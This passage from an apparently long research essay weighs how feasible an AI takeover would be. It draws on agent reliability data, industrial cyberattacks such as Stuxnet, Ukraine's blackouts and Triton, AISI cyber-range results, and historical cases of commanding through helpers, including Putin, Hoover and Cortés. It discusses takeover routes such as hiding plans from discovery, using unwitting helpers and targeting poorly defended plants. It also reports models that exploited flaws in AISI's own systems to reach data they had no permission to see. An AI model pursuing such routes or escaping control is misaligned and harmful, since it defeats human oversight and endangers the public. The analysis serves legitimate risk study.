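With k = 1 this is Ord's original model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model and for people. The best AI models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and took 0.6 as typical for AI agents.

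Compared with a constant failure rate, k = 0.6 makes long tasks look better and short ones look worse. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time under the constant rate but 20% with k = 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed 31% of the time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes under the constant rate and about 50 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. He concludes that nobody really knows how long 99% horizons are. This uncertainty makes a takeover plan hard to judge, because a plan with many steps and no second tries needs very high reliability at each step.

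It is also unclear why the rate falls. Agents may be recovering from their mistakes, or the tasks may differ in difficulty, as Ord suggested in 2025, so that the ones an agent can do at all are mostly ones it can do at length. GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on a large share of tasks, which fits the second explanation. The two curves cannot show which explanation is right, because they compare success across tasks of different lengths and do not record when an agent went wrong.

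On OpenAI's own research tasks, success rates also fell less with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of tasks twice that long, where a constant rate would predict 21%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the March figures as 23% and 13%, where a constant rate would predict 5%. The type of work made at least as much difference as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

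### From software to physical work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They involve no other agents and few limits on resources. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and results from real offices are consistent with this. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

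Errors would also be harder to recover from in physical work. An agent that writes faulty code can read the error message, restore the previous version and try again within seconds. A wrong cut wastes the metal, and a contaminated culture may look healthy for days. Each new attempt needs materials and often someone willing to repeat the work, who may start asking questions. With the same error rate per step, a physical plan would therefore tend to be lower in the table above than a software plan.

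Better models will make fewer errors, and Faisal reports that in METR's latest results, the length of task that leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. But some errors come from the people and machines that carry out the plan. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of failure, with three percentage points due to the planner's mistakes and two due to a courier, a contractor or a worn part. Eliminating the planner's mistakes would raise the chance of completing a 20-step plan without retries from 36% to 67%. To do better, the planner would need more dependable intermediaries, fewer steps, or chances to retry unnoticed.

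## Acting through machines: what cyberattacks on physical equipment have achieved

An AI system without a body would have to act through people or machines, and machines seem more dependable because they cannot refuse an order or report it to the police. Computers now run most large plants. Hackers have damaged or interrupted physical equipment by taking over those computers, but there are few confirmed cases. The best-documented ones, in Iran and Ukraine, took between one and a half and five years to prepare.

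### From a computer to a machine

An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that runs a physical plant, such as a power grid or a factory. The controllers drive motors, valves and circuit breakers, while sensors report what the equipment is doing. Operators follow the process on screens and send commands from there. Most companies also have an office network for email and accounts, where intruders often start.

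Causing a physical effect through a computer takes more knowledge than stealing files from it, because the attacker must also know what equipment is connected and how it will respond. Two plants that make the same product may have different pumps, wiring and settings, so a command that stops a motor in one may do nothing in the other.

Even the right command may not have the intended effect. Engineers expect parts to fail and operators to make mistakes, so they install safety devices that stop a machine when its pressure, speed or temperature leaves a safe range. These devices can do this whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Staff can often disconnect the computers and work the equipment by hand, and repair crews can replace whatever breaks.

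A hacker who takes over a plant's controllers has direct control of the machines, but only until the owner notices and takes it back.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between computers), damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Press reports attributed the worm to the United States and Israel. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021), a study of why cyber operations tend to disappoint, cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop.

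According to The Christian Science Monitor, the number of installed centrifuges at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, but by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, more than a tenth. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that these machines had broken and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. The number of breakages attributable to Stuxnet is uncertain because this type of centrifuge often broke anyway. The losses were higher than expected, but they came during a long period of poor performance.

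Iran replaced the machines. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the American research group that published this analysis, concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. But the worm had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, according to the passages that Iran Times quotes. ISIS (2011) also tracked the plant's output of enriched uranium per unit of uranium fed in. This ratio rose after the attack, and by October 2011 it was back to about its level in summer 2009, just before the worm is thought to have arrived.

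The damage may have mattered more in the long run. ISIS estimated that Iran might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had installed 9,000 and already lost 1,000 to routine breakage, which left enough material for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing another 1,000 would reduce that to 1,000 to 4,000. Enrichment also stopped temporarily in November 2010, but Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, could only raise the possibility that Stuxnet had caused it.

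The frequent breakages probably helped hide the attack, since a few more broken centrifuges would not have looked like sabotage. Many more failures would have been harder to explain, so the need for secrecy may have limited the damage. The worm spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010 as a result.

Cruder methods have done more damage than Stuxnet at the same site. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant.

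### The Ukrainian power cuts

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine by remotely disconnecting some thirty substations. They also flooded the power companies' phone lines with calls and, ninety minutes later, deleted data from the companies' computers to hinder the repair. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. Maschmeyer attributes the attack to Sandworm, a hacker group linked to Russian military intelligence, and estimates the lost electricity at about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily energy consumption.

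The preparation had taken nineteen months. Sandworm sent its first deceptive emails to the companies in May 2014 and took about five months to reach the control systems. Maschmeyer says the group then spent another fourteen months learning how to operate the equipment. All the companies discovered the intrusion months before the attack, but none reported it or acted on it. He therefore attributes Sandworm's success mainly to luck.

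A year later, Sandworm attempted a more ambitious attack. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, its malware shut down a substation near Kyiv, cutting about 203 megawatts of power, enough for around 600,000 Ukrainian households at average consumption. The grid operator had learned from the first attack, so it switched to manual control and restored all the power in 75 minutes.

The second attack could in theory have done lasting damage to equipment and caused outages of a few days. But the hackers had misunderstood how the equipment read network addresses, so some of their commands were meaningless. This was an ordinary planning error by the hackers, not one introduced by an intermediary, and it showed up only during the attack.

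### Triton and the safety system

In 2017, intruders planted malware known as Triton at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to target its safety system, a separate set of controllers that stops the process if it becomes dangerous. If the safety system had stopped working without anyone noticing, a later fault or attack could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

The plant shut down safely. FireEye, a security company that investigated the incident, reported in December 2017 that the safety controllers had several processors that checked one another's programs. When the intruders tried to change the programs, this check found a mismatch, which the controllers treated as a fault, and they stopped the process. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident. US prosecutors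 later said in an indictment that the malware had caused two emergency shutdowns.

The engineers had designed the controllers to fail safe, which means that they stop the plant whenever they cannot confirm that they are working correctly, even if nobody has recognised an attack. A single detectable mistake by an intruder trying to cause an explosion was therefore enough to stop the process. The shutdown also prompted the investigation that exposed the malware.

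Shutting down equipment protects against an attack only where stopping is safe. A chemical plant loses production when it shuts down, but shutting down a power grid cuts off its customers' electricity, which is the harm the protection was meant to prevent. That is one reason hackers managed to cause a blackout in Ukraine but no explosion in Saudi Arabia.

### Lindsay on Stuxnet

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that Stuxnet shows how cyber weapons can slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many commentators had instead seen it as the start of a new kind of war, in which weak states or small groups could cripple strong ones from a distance. Lindsay argues that turning a software flaw into a weapon that does specific physical damage is very complex, which makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people tend to think. He also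 expects such attacks to appeal most to states that can already deter serious retaliation.

Lindsay points out that the evidence for some famous earlier cases is weak. One Cold War memoir describes a huge pipeline explosion in the Soviet Union in 1982, supposedly caused by software the CIA had tampered with, but there is little evidence for the story. Some people blamed hackers for blackouts in Brazil in 2007 and 2009, though both had simpler explanations. The record could also be missing real attacks, since successful sabotage might be mistaken for ordinary breakage, as Stuxnet's was for a while.

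His argument is strongest on how much support the attack needed. He cites a report in *The New York Times* that described Israeli tests of the worm as crucial to its success. Few attackers could arrange such tests. In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, he treated Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns, which makes it even less like something a lone hacker could repeat.

However, a single case cannot show that weaker attackers will always lack this ability. In 2013, skilled labour was one of the resources only a strong state could supply in large amounts. AI could make that labour much cheaper, but it would not by itself provide centrifuges to practise on.

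### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer offers a more general explanation. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly getting into a system that someone else built and using it against its owner. A hacker has to find a weakness, exploit it unseen, gain control of the system unseen, and keep that control long enough to produce the desired effect. The work involved limits three things:

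- Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control covers both the hacked system and the effects that the hacker produces through it.

Improving speed, intensity or control tends to make the other two worse. A hacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and so makes more mistakes. A larger effect requires access to more systems, or more sensitive ones, which raises the risk of discovery. Tighter control takes more preparation and usually means attacking fewer targets. Intensity corresponds to the size of a plan's effect, and control mostly to its reliability. All three depend on secrecy, since victims who discover the intrusion can delete the malware and repair the weakness.

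Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations in Ukraine, using interviews with Ukrainian experts, leaked documents and forensic reports. He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attackers. Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many industrial plants used Russian technology. Two of the operations were the power cuts, and the other three targeted ordinary computers.

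| Operation | Preparation | Main effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed days before a presidential election | Within about 20 hours, from backups |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation near Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine alone | Data on infected computers lost for good |
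| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Damage was reversible |

NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, had by far the largest effect. Maschmeyer estimates that it reduced Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5%. But it also spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft, and it led to American sanctions. Sandworm took twice as long over BadRabbit and added controls on its spread, and the effect was negligible.

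### How well the trilemma fits

Stuxnet fits well. Its makers wanted precise damage to sensitive machines, spent years preparing, and still lost control of where the worm spread. Triton fits more loosely. The intruders aimed for a severe effect and lacked the control to produce it, but it is hard to say how their speed compares with anyone else's.

The two power cuts are a less convincing test of the trade-off than they first appear. Maschmeyer counts preparation for both from May 2014, so the 31 months for the second include the 19 months for the first. If only the twelve months between the 2015 and 2016 attacks count, the more ambitious attack took less time to prepare. Sandworm could reuse what it had learned from the first attack, which suggests that experience eases the trade-off. Maschmeyer also rates the intensity of the second attack by what it could have done, although its actual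 effect was smaller than that of the first.

The preparation times may also include deliberate waiting. Maschmeyer says the 2015 attack could plausibly have been retaliation for the sabotage of Crimea's power lines a month earlier, though he finds no conclusive evidence. If Sandworm had access ready and waited for a reason to use it, the work took less than nineteen months. Others have suggested that the attacks were signals or tests. Maschmeyer doubts that anyone would spend years on a weapon just to test it, but if the hackers did hold back, the short outages are weak evidence of the most they could have achieved.

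Researchers also disagree about how useful such operations are. Healey argues in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer's low estimate of their usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations can serve many purposes but tend to be less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. A takeover would be an extremely important goal, though a patient AI system could pursue it without urgency.

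The main difficulty in applying the trilemma to AI is that it holds only when everything else, including the attacker's skill, stays the same. A much more skilled hacker might be faster, cause more damage and keep better control than Sandworm did, while still facing trade-offs among the three. Maschmeyer allows for rare exceptions in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky, and AI might supply the skill.

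### AI on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the aim is to steal data from a protected internal database, so success has no physical effect even within the simulation.

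In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

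The other range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure did not show whether it could handle the industrial part. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the attack either. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

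These results show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, at least on a weak network. But AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, whereas Sandworm had to wait for an employee to open an attachment. The ranges also have no active defenders and lack many common defensive tools. A model is not penalised for setting off an alarm, so it can fail and try again without anyone noticing. Under the chain model, these conditions are the most favourable for the attacker.

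A simulated plant also leaves out much of what stopped the real attacks. In the simulation, nobody can drive out to a substation and restore the power by hand. The equipment has no worn parts or unrecorded repairs, and it behaves only as the range's designers programmed it to. AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges.

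AISI also let models look for weaknesses in its own live systems, and several found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had discovered before. The most capable models combined several flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. But the method that produced the most serious-looking reports also produced the most false alarms, and engineers had to check the findings.

### Which costs AI lowers

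AI most clearly reduces the effort needed to break into computers. It helps with both finding a weakness and working out how to exploit it, which Epoch AI treats as separate skills. The effort needed is also falling quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models tested exceeded that trend.

The attackers behind the 2015 power cut spent about five of their nineteen months of preparation getting from the first emails to the control systems. An AI system that did this part instantly would still have needed the other fourteen months, making the preparation only about 1.4 times as fast. If it had also learned to operate the equipment ten times faster, the whole preparation would have taken about six weeks. Most of the time an AI system could save therefore depends on how quickly it can learn about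 a particular plant.

Some of that learning comes from reading, which AI does quickly. A more careful reader might have caught the 2016 mistake about network addresses, if the answer was in the documentation. An intruder inside the plant's network could also learn from its sensor data. But sensors mostly record normal operation, so finding out how a machine breaks may require breaking one. Stuxnet's makers had somewhere to test it. An AI system without machines to test on would have to persuade someone to run the tests, rely on a simulation, or accept a greater risk of failure.

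AI does little to overcome the safeguards that a plant's owner has in place, because an attacker's intelligence does not remove a manual switch or a stock of spare parts. A better planner could, however, look for plants without them. Maschmeyer describes the Ukrainian power plants as Soviet-era, and more automated ones might take longer to restore. This protection varies from plant to plant and does not set a fixed limit on the size of an attack.

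Cheap skilled labour could have its largest effect on the scale of attacks. Dragos, an industrial security company, judged that the damaging technique in the 2016 attack would be very difficult to use on many sites. One reason is that someone has to study each site. Many copies of a model could each study a different site at the same time, so an attack on twenty plants might take little longer to prepare than an attack on one.

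An attack that required many intrusions would be harder to keep secret. If each intrusion had a 5% chance of discovery, and one discovery was enough to alert everyone, twenty intrusions would all stay hidden only 36% of the time. Better hacking could lower the 5% figure, and defenders could raise it by using AI to search their own networks. A discovery also helps defenders only if someone acts on it, which the Ukrainian power companies failed to do in 2015.

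An attacker's aim also affects which obstacles matter. NotPetya did the most harm of the five Ukrainian operations even though its makers lost control of it, so the difficulty of controlling an attack is a weak safeguard against someone who only wants disruption. It is a stronger safeguard against an attacker who wants to keep the plant running afterwards, which takes fuel, maintenance and staff willing to come to work.

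## Commanding through other people: the historical evidence

Dictators, crime bosses and conquerors have relied on other people to carry out their plans, so their record is the closest historical evidence of what an AI system could achieve through human helpers. Their results were mixed. Vladimir Putin's intelligence officers misled him badly about Ukraine in 2022, but Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in 1521 with an army that was about 99% local allies.

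### Elkus on friction that only humans meet

Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that takeover stories apply friction only to the humans. In one story he retells, from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, an AI without a body uses bribery, blackmail and persuasion to build a network of accomplices, and governments find out too late. In another, from the forum LessWrong, a company's language model escapes, wins the cooperation of China and Iran, and wrecks American government within weeks. The humans in both stories struggle and improvise, while the machine has no serious difficulty getting people to do what it wants.

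Elkus thinks real helpers would be much less convenient. Their interests differ from the planner's, their behaviour is hard to predict, and they sometimes act against their own interests, so a planner can't rely on them to be selfish. He observes that researchers have put great effort into studying how machines might carry out human wishes wrongly, but almost none into how humans might frustrate a machine's goals. Yet people already do this. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trigger higher fares, and fraudsters sell fake clicks from fake users, which corrupts the data a machine would use to learn how people behave.

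His largest example is the failure of American health authorities to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. These authorities had enormous combined capacity to process information, and he considers their task far easier than a hostile takeover. But it was harder in one respect, because a mask campaign needs most of the population to comply, while a plotter needs only a few people and can use whoever says yes. If one person in a thousand will do an odd job for a stranger, a planner who writes to 10,000 people gets about ten helpers. But the other 9,990 have also seen the offer, and any of them may report it. In this example, people's unpredictability is a bigger risk to the plan's secrecy than to its chance of finding help.

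Elkus concedes that none of his objections "decisively refute" takeover scenarios. He calls the stories bad science fiction because, in them, human selfishness and irrationality only help the machine. The criticism is fair, and it supports the weak conclusion that takeover would be slower and less certain than the stories suggest. He ends by imagining an AI that simulates all this friction and decides that ruling people isn't worth the trouble. But a system that could simulate people that well might also find plans that avoid the worst of the friction.

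### The principal-agent problem

Economists study this difficulty as the principal-agent problem. The principal wants a job done, and the agent (here a human helper, not an AI agent) does it. The helper has their own interests, knows things the principal doesn't, and chooses what to report.

A simple calculation shows why supervision matters. Suppose a helper receives a payment w if the job seems to have gone well, and could gain an extra g by cheating, for example by using cheap materials. The principal catches cheating with probability q and then withholds the payment. Honest work earns w, while cheating earns (1 − q)w + g on average, so honesty pays only if

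w ≥ g/q

If cheating is worth $1,000, a principal must pay at least $2,000 to deter it if they catch half of all cheats, and $20,000 if they catch 5%. An AI system could check some work, such as code or bank transfers, almost perfectly. For physical work done off camera, it would have to take the helper's word or pay someone else to look.

The calculation also assumes that helpers expect to be paid. An anonymous employer that pays in advance loses its leverage over the helper, but if it offers to pay afterwards, helpers may not trust it. If the work is illegal, neither side can go to court. Threats could replace payment, but frightened people tend to report whatever keeps them safe. An essay on the website Portside describes a version of this problem as the "dictator trap", in which the more a ruler cracks down on criticism, the worse his information gets.

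### Putin's intelligence on Ukraine

Elkus's main case is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Putin planned it largely in secret with a small group of advisers, and he relied on others to find out who would resist and who would collaborate. In Elkus's account, informants, spies and senior officers each passed on what the next person wanted to hear as the reports moved up to Putin, whom nobody could contradict.

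Researchers have confirmed much of this. *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities* (Riehle, 2024) describes the Fifth Service, the branch of Russia's FSB security service that covers Ukraine. It reportedly assured Putin that Ukrainians would welcome the removal of their leaders, while the FSB expected victory within days. One FSB officer boasted that he had already picked out his apartment in Kyiv. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) examines the covert side of the war for RUSI, a British defence research institute. According to RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness*, the study found a systemic habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors.

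The FSB's organisation made this worse. RUSI's *The Kaleidoscopic Campaigning of Russia's Special Services* describes a department that both told agent handlers what to collect and wrote the assessments of target countries, so its analysts were partly judging their own department's work. The agencies also seem to have faced little punishment for flattery. CEPA, an American research institute, reports that Putin decided against a purge even though the Fifth Service's briefings had been disastrously inaccurate.

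Dishonest reporting explains only part of the failure. A few weeks before the invasion, the FSB sponsored a poll of Ukrainians, who had no reason to flatter Putin. Only 27% trusted the president's office, and 40% were unwilling to serve in the military or otherwise resist an invasion. But 68% trusted the army, and 51% thought it could repel an invader. An analyst who hoped for an easy victory could find support in the first two figures and overlook the warning in the others.

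According to BBC News' *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, Putin also heard at least one doubt from the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, who said his service needed more time and asked him to delay the invasion, but Putin refused. In *The autocrat's intelligence paradox*, Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld (2023) hold Putin himself responsible and consider the failure typical of autocrats. An AI system that gave unwelcome reports their proper weight would avoid this part of the problem.

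An AI system would still have difficulty predicting what millions of people will do. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) finds that Western assessments of Russia's capability and Ukraine's ability to resist also had gaps. French military intelligence correctly expected that an invasion would seriously harm Russia, but wrongly inferred that Putin would probably choose another option. These analysts did not work for Putin, so fear of him cannot explain their mistakes.

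Russia's helpers did better at simpler tasks. RUSI quotes Watling and colleagues' finding that Russia recruited a large network of agents in Ukraine before the invasion, and that much of its support apparatus survived to supply a steady stream of information. The principal-agent problem may explain the difference. A handler can check a report of where aircraft are parked against a satellite photograph or the next report, but nobody could check a claim that the public would welcome Russian troops until the troops arrived. An AI system's helpers would probably also be fairly reliable on facts it can verify and much less reliable on the judgements it most needs.

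An AI system might have one large advantage over Putin because it could talk to every informant itself. Suppose each person in a chain passes on bad news 70% of the time. Bad news that passes through four people reaches the top only 24% of the time (0.7^4), while an informant who reports directly delivers it 70% of the time. Many copies of a model could hold thousands of these conversations at once, which a human ruler could not do, though the informants could still lie.

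### A gang run from prison

Yudkowsky and Soares cite crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison as a precedent for indirect control. Larry Hoover, the leader of the Gangster Disciples in Chicago, is one of the best-documented examples. An Illinois court sentenced him in 1973 to 150 to 200 years for murder, and he kept running the gang from state prisons for about two decades. By the 1990s it had thousands of members, a formal hierarchy and a tax on drug dealers, and prosecutors estimated its drug income at about $100 million a year.

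Hoover gave his orders largely through visitors, which left him open to surveillance. In 1993, federal agents hid transmitters in the badges his visitors had to wear and recorded the conversations. Prosecutors charged him and dozens of others in 1995, and a jury convicted him in 1997. He received further life sentences and went to a federal prison in Colorado that cut him off from almost all outside contact. The gang lost much of its central leadership and later broke up into smaller factions.

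Hoover's case shows that a prisoner can direct a large business on the outside for many years. But he had helped build the gang before he went to prison, so its members already knew him and had reasons to obey. He also had people who could punish the disobedient, and many members could expect to serve time themselves in prisons where the gang was strong. An AI system recruiting strangers would start without a reputation or enforcers, and would have to acquire both through the same kind of helpers it was trying to control.

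An AI system might have many more ways to communicate than Hoover did, but whether they would be safer from interception depends on where the system runs. A model on its developer's computers is like Hoover in prison, because the people who hold it can record everything it writes. A model that had copied itself to other machines would be harder to monitor. It is also hard to know how often absent leaders keep control. Hoover is famous because he succeeded for so long and because prosecutors recorded him. Bosses whose gangs dropped them once they were in prison get less attention, as do any who have never been caught.

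### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, using three conquests as evidence, that a small force can occasionally take over large parts of the world with only modest advantages. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When the city rose against the Spaniards in 1520, they fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Cortés then allied with the city of Tlaxcala and launched a general uprising. For the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors.

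The second conquest is Francisco Pizarro's. He arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor during a civil war and a plague. The third is Afonso de Albuquerque's. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks these men succeeded through somewhat better technology combined with skilful strategy and diplomacy. For AI, he suggests a scenario in which two groups of people are in conflict, the group with AI advisers wins, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

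Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. When critics stressed the role of disease, he added the caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said further reading had not changed his overall opinion. Afonso's conquests support Kokotajlo's view, because Afonso made them without the help of a plague or a civil war.

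Cortés avoided much of the principal-agent problem because many of his allies already wanted to defeat the Aztecs. Warriors from Tlaxcala didn't need close supervision to fight an old enemy. An AI system could likewise look for a faction, company or government that already wanted the next step of its plan, which would greatly reduce friction for as long as their interests matched. But some of Cortés's allies abandoned him partway through, and until the end it was unclear whether he or the Tlaxcalans were using the other. The Spaniards prevailed later by breaking their treaties and taking control of the whole region.

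That last step is the hardest for an AI system to copy, because it needs some way to overpower former allies. Kokotajlo proposes that it could use the people who still obeyed it to put down those who didn't. The British East India Company, which appears in longer lists of takeover precedents, did something similar. This trading firm relied on a mostly Indian army for about a century and came to rule much of India. When many of those soldiers rebelled in 1857, British troops and loyal Indian units defeated them, but the Company lost its power to the British government the next year.

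Cortés also had advantages that an adviser on a screen would lack. He could seize an emperor in person, and his allies could watch his men fight before deciding whether to back them. But he started with little more than rumours about the empire and needed interpreters to speak to anyone in it. An AI system would know far more about the people it dealt with and could speak to them in their own languages.

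These conquests are famous because they worked, so they may be unrepresentative. Kokotajlo replies that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But expeditions elsewhere ended in disaster. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led one to Florida, where about 300 men marched inland and only four survived. He found no emperor to take hostage and no large empire whose subjects he could turn against it. This suggests that a small group can gain control quickly where it can capture existing chains of command, which modern states and companies have. We can learn little about secrecy from these conquests, because the Aztecs knew that Cortés had arrived.

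### How quickly secrets leak

A plan that does need secrecy becomes riskier with every person who knows about it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, devised a model of this risk to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumes that N people know a secret, that each has the same small chance p of revealing it in a given year, and that a single leak exposes everything. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as a constant yearly rate, which makes the probability of exposure within t years

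L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), involved up to 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years. This gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, gives nearly the same value. Misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory, which involved 500 people and stayed secret for six years, gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the PRISM value.

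For a secret that has to last five years, the lowest and highest estimates give:

| People who know | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

A group of ten is fairly safe from exposure under either estimate. A group of 1,000 would probably keep its secret under one estimate and probably be exposed under the other, so the risk for larger groups depends heavily on p.

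The value of p is very uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the model counts the staff of whole institutions instead of the people who knew. The 30,000 for PRISM are all the NSA's employees. If only 300 of them had known, the same method would give a p 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators. Hagen also points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which biases p upward, and nobody can count the secrets that have held.

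The three cases don't fit the model well either. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that none of the people who exposed the cases was a conspirator. Each had found out what others in the same institution were doing. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. A leak also doesn't always end a plot, since people may not believe it, and a plot needs secrecy only until it has achieved its aim.

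The mathematics has problems too. In the original formula, the chance that a secret had already leaked could fall over time if the group keeping it shrank, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this without changing the results for groups of constant size. The yearly rate also cannot exceed one, however many people know, so the model never puts the chance of exposure in the first year above 63%. This cap makes little difference for small groups but understates the risk for very large ones.

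### Helpers who do not know the plan

Grimes says that only people who know about the deception count towards N. If an AI system gave a thousand contractors ordinary-looking jobs and told none of them the purpose, N would be zero, and so would the formula's estimate of the chance of a leak. But people who don't know there is a secret have no reason to keep it. They may describe the work to friends, post photographs of it or declare the income to the tax office. Someone could work out the plan from such details, and the formula leaves out this risk because it covers only leaks by people who know. The risk depends on how strange each job looks and whether anyone compares the jobs.

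Keeping helpers ignorant also makes them less useful. Most people who worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War did not know what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk "Los Alamos from Below" that the technicians who ran his group's calculating machines had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them what the numbers were for, they invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months, nine times the previous rate. He also recalled that workers at a uranium plant in Tennessee had been storing material dangerously because nobody had explained the risk.

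These are one man's memories, and other changes may have helped the technicians. Still, a helper who doesn't know the goal can't notice when an instruction no longer serves it. The planner must then foresee every difficulty itself, or explain more and reveal the secret to more people.

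## Trials in which AI systems directed people

Since 2025, companies and researchers have let language models organise events, run shops and hire workers. These trials are the most direct evidence of how well recent models get things done through people. The agents often got what they asked for, but they needed a lot of human help and made some expensive mistakes. The trials are a poor guide to how a hidden system would fare, because none of the agents was trying to seize power and all of them worked openly with their owners' support.

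### The AI Village

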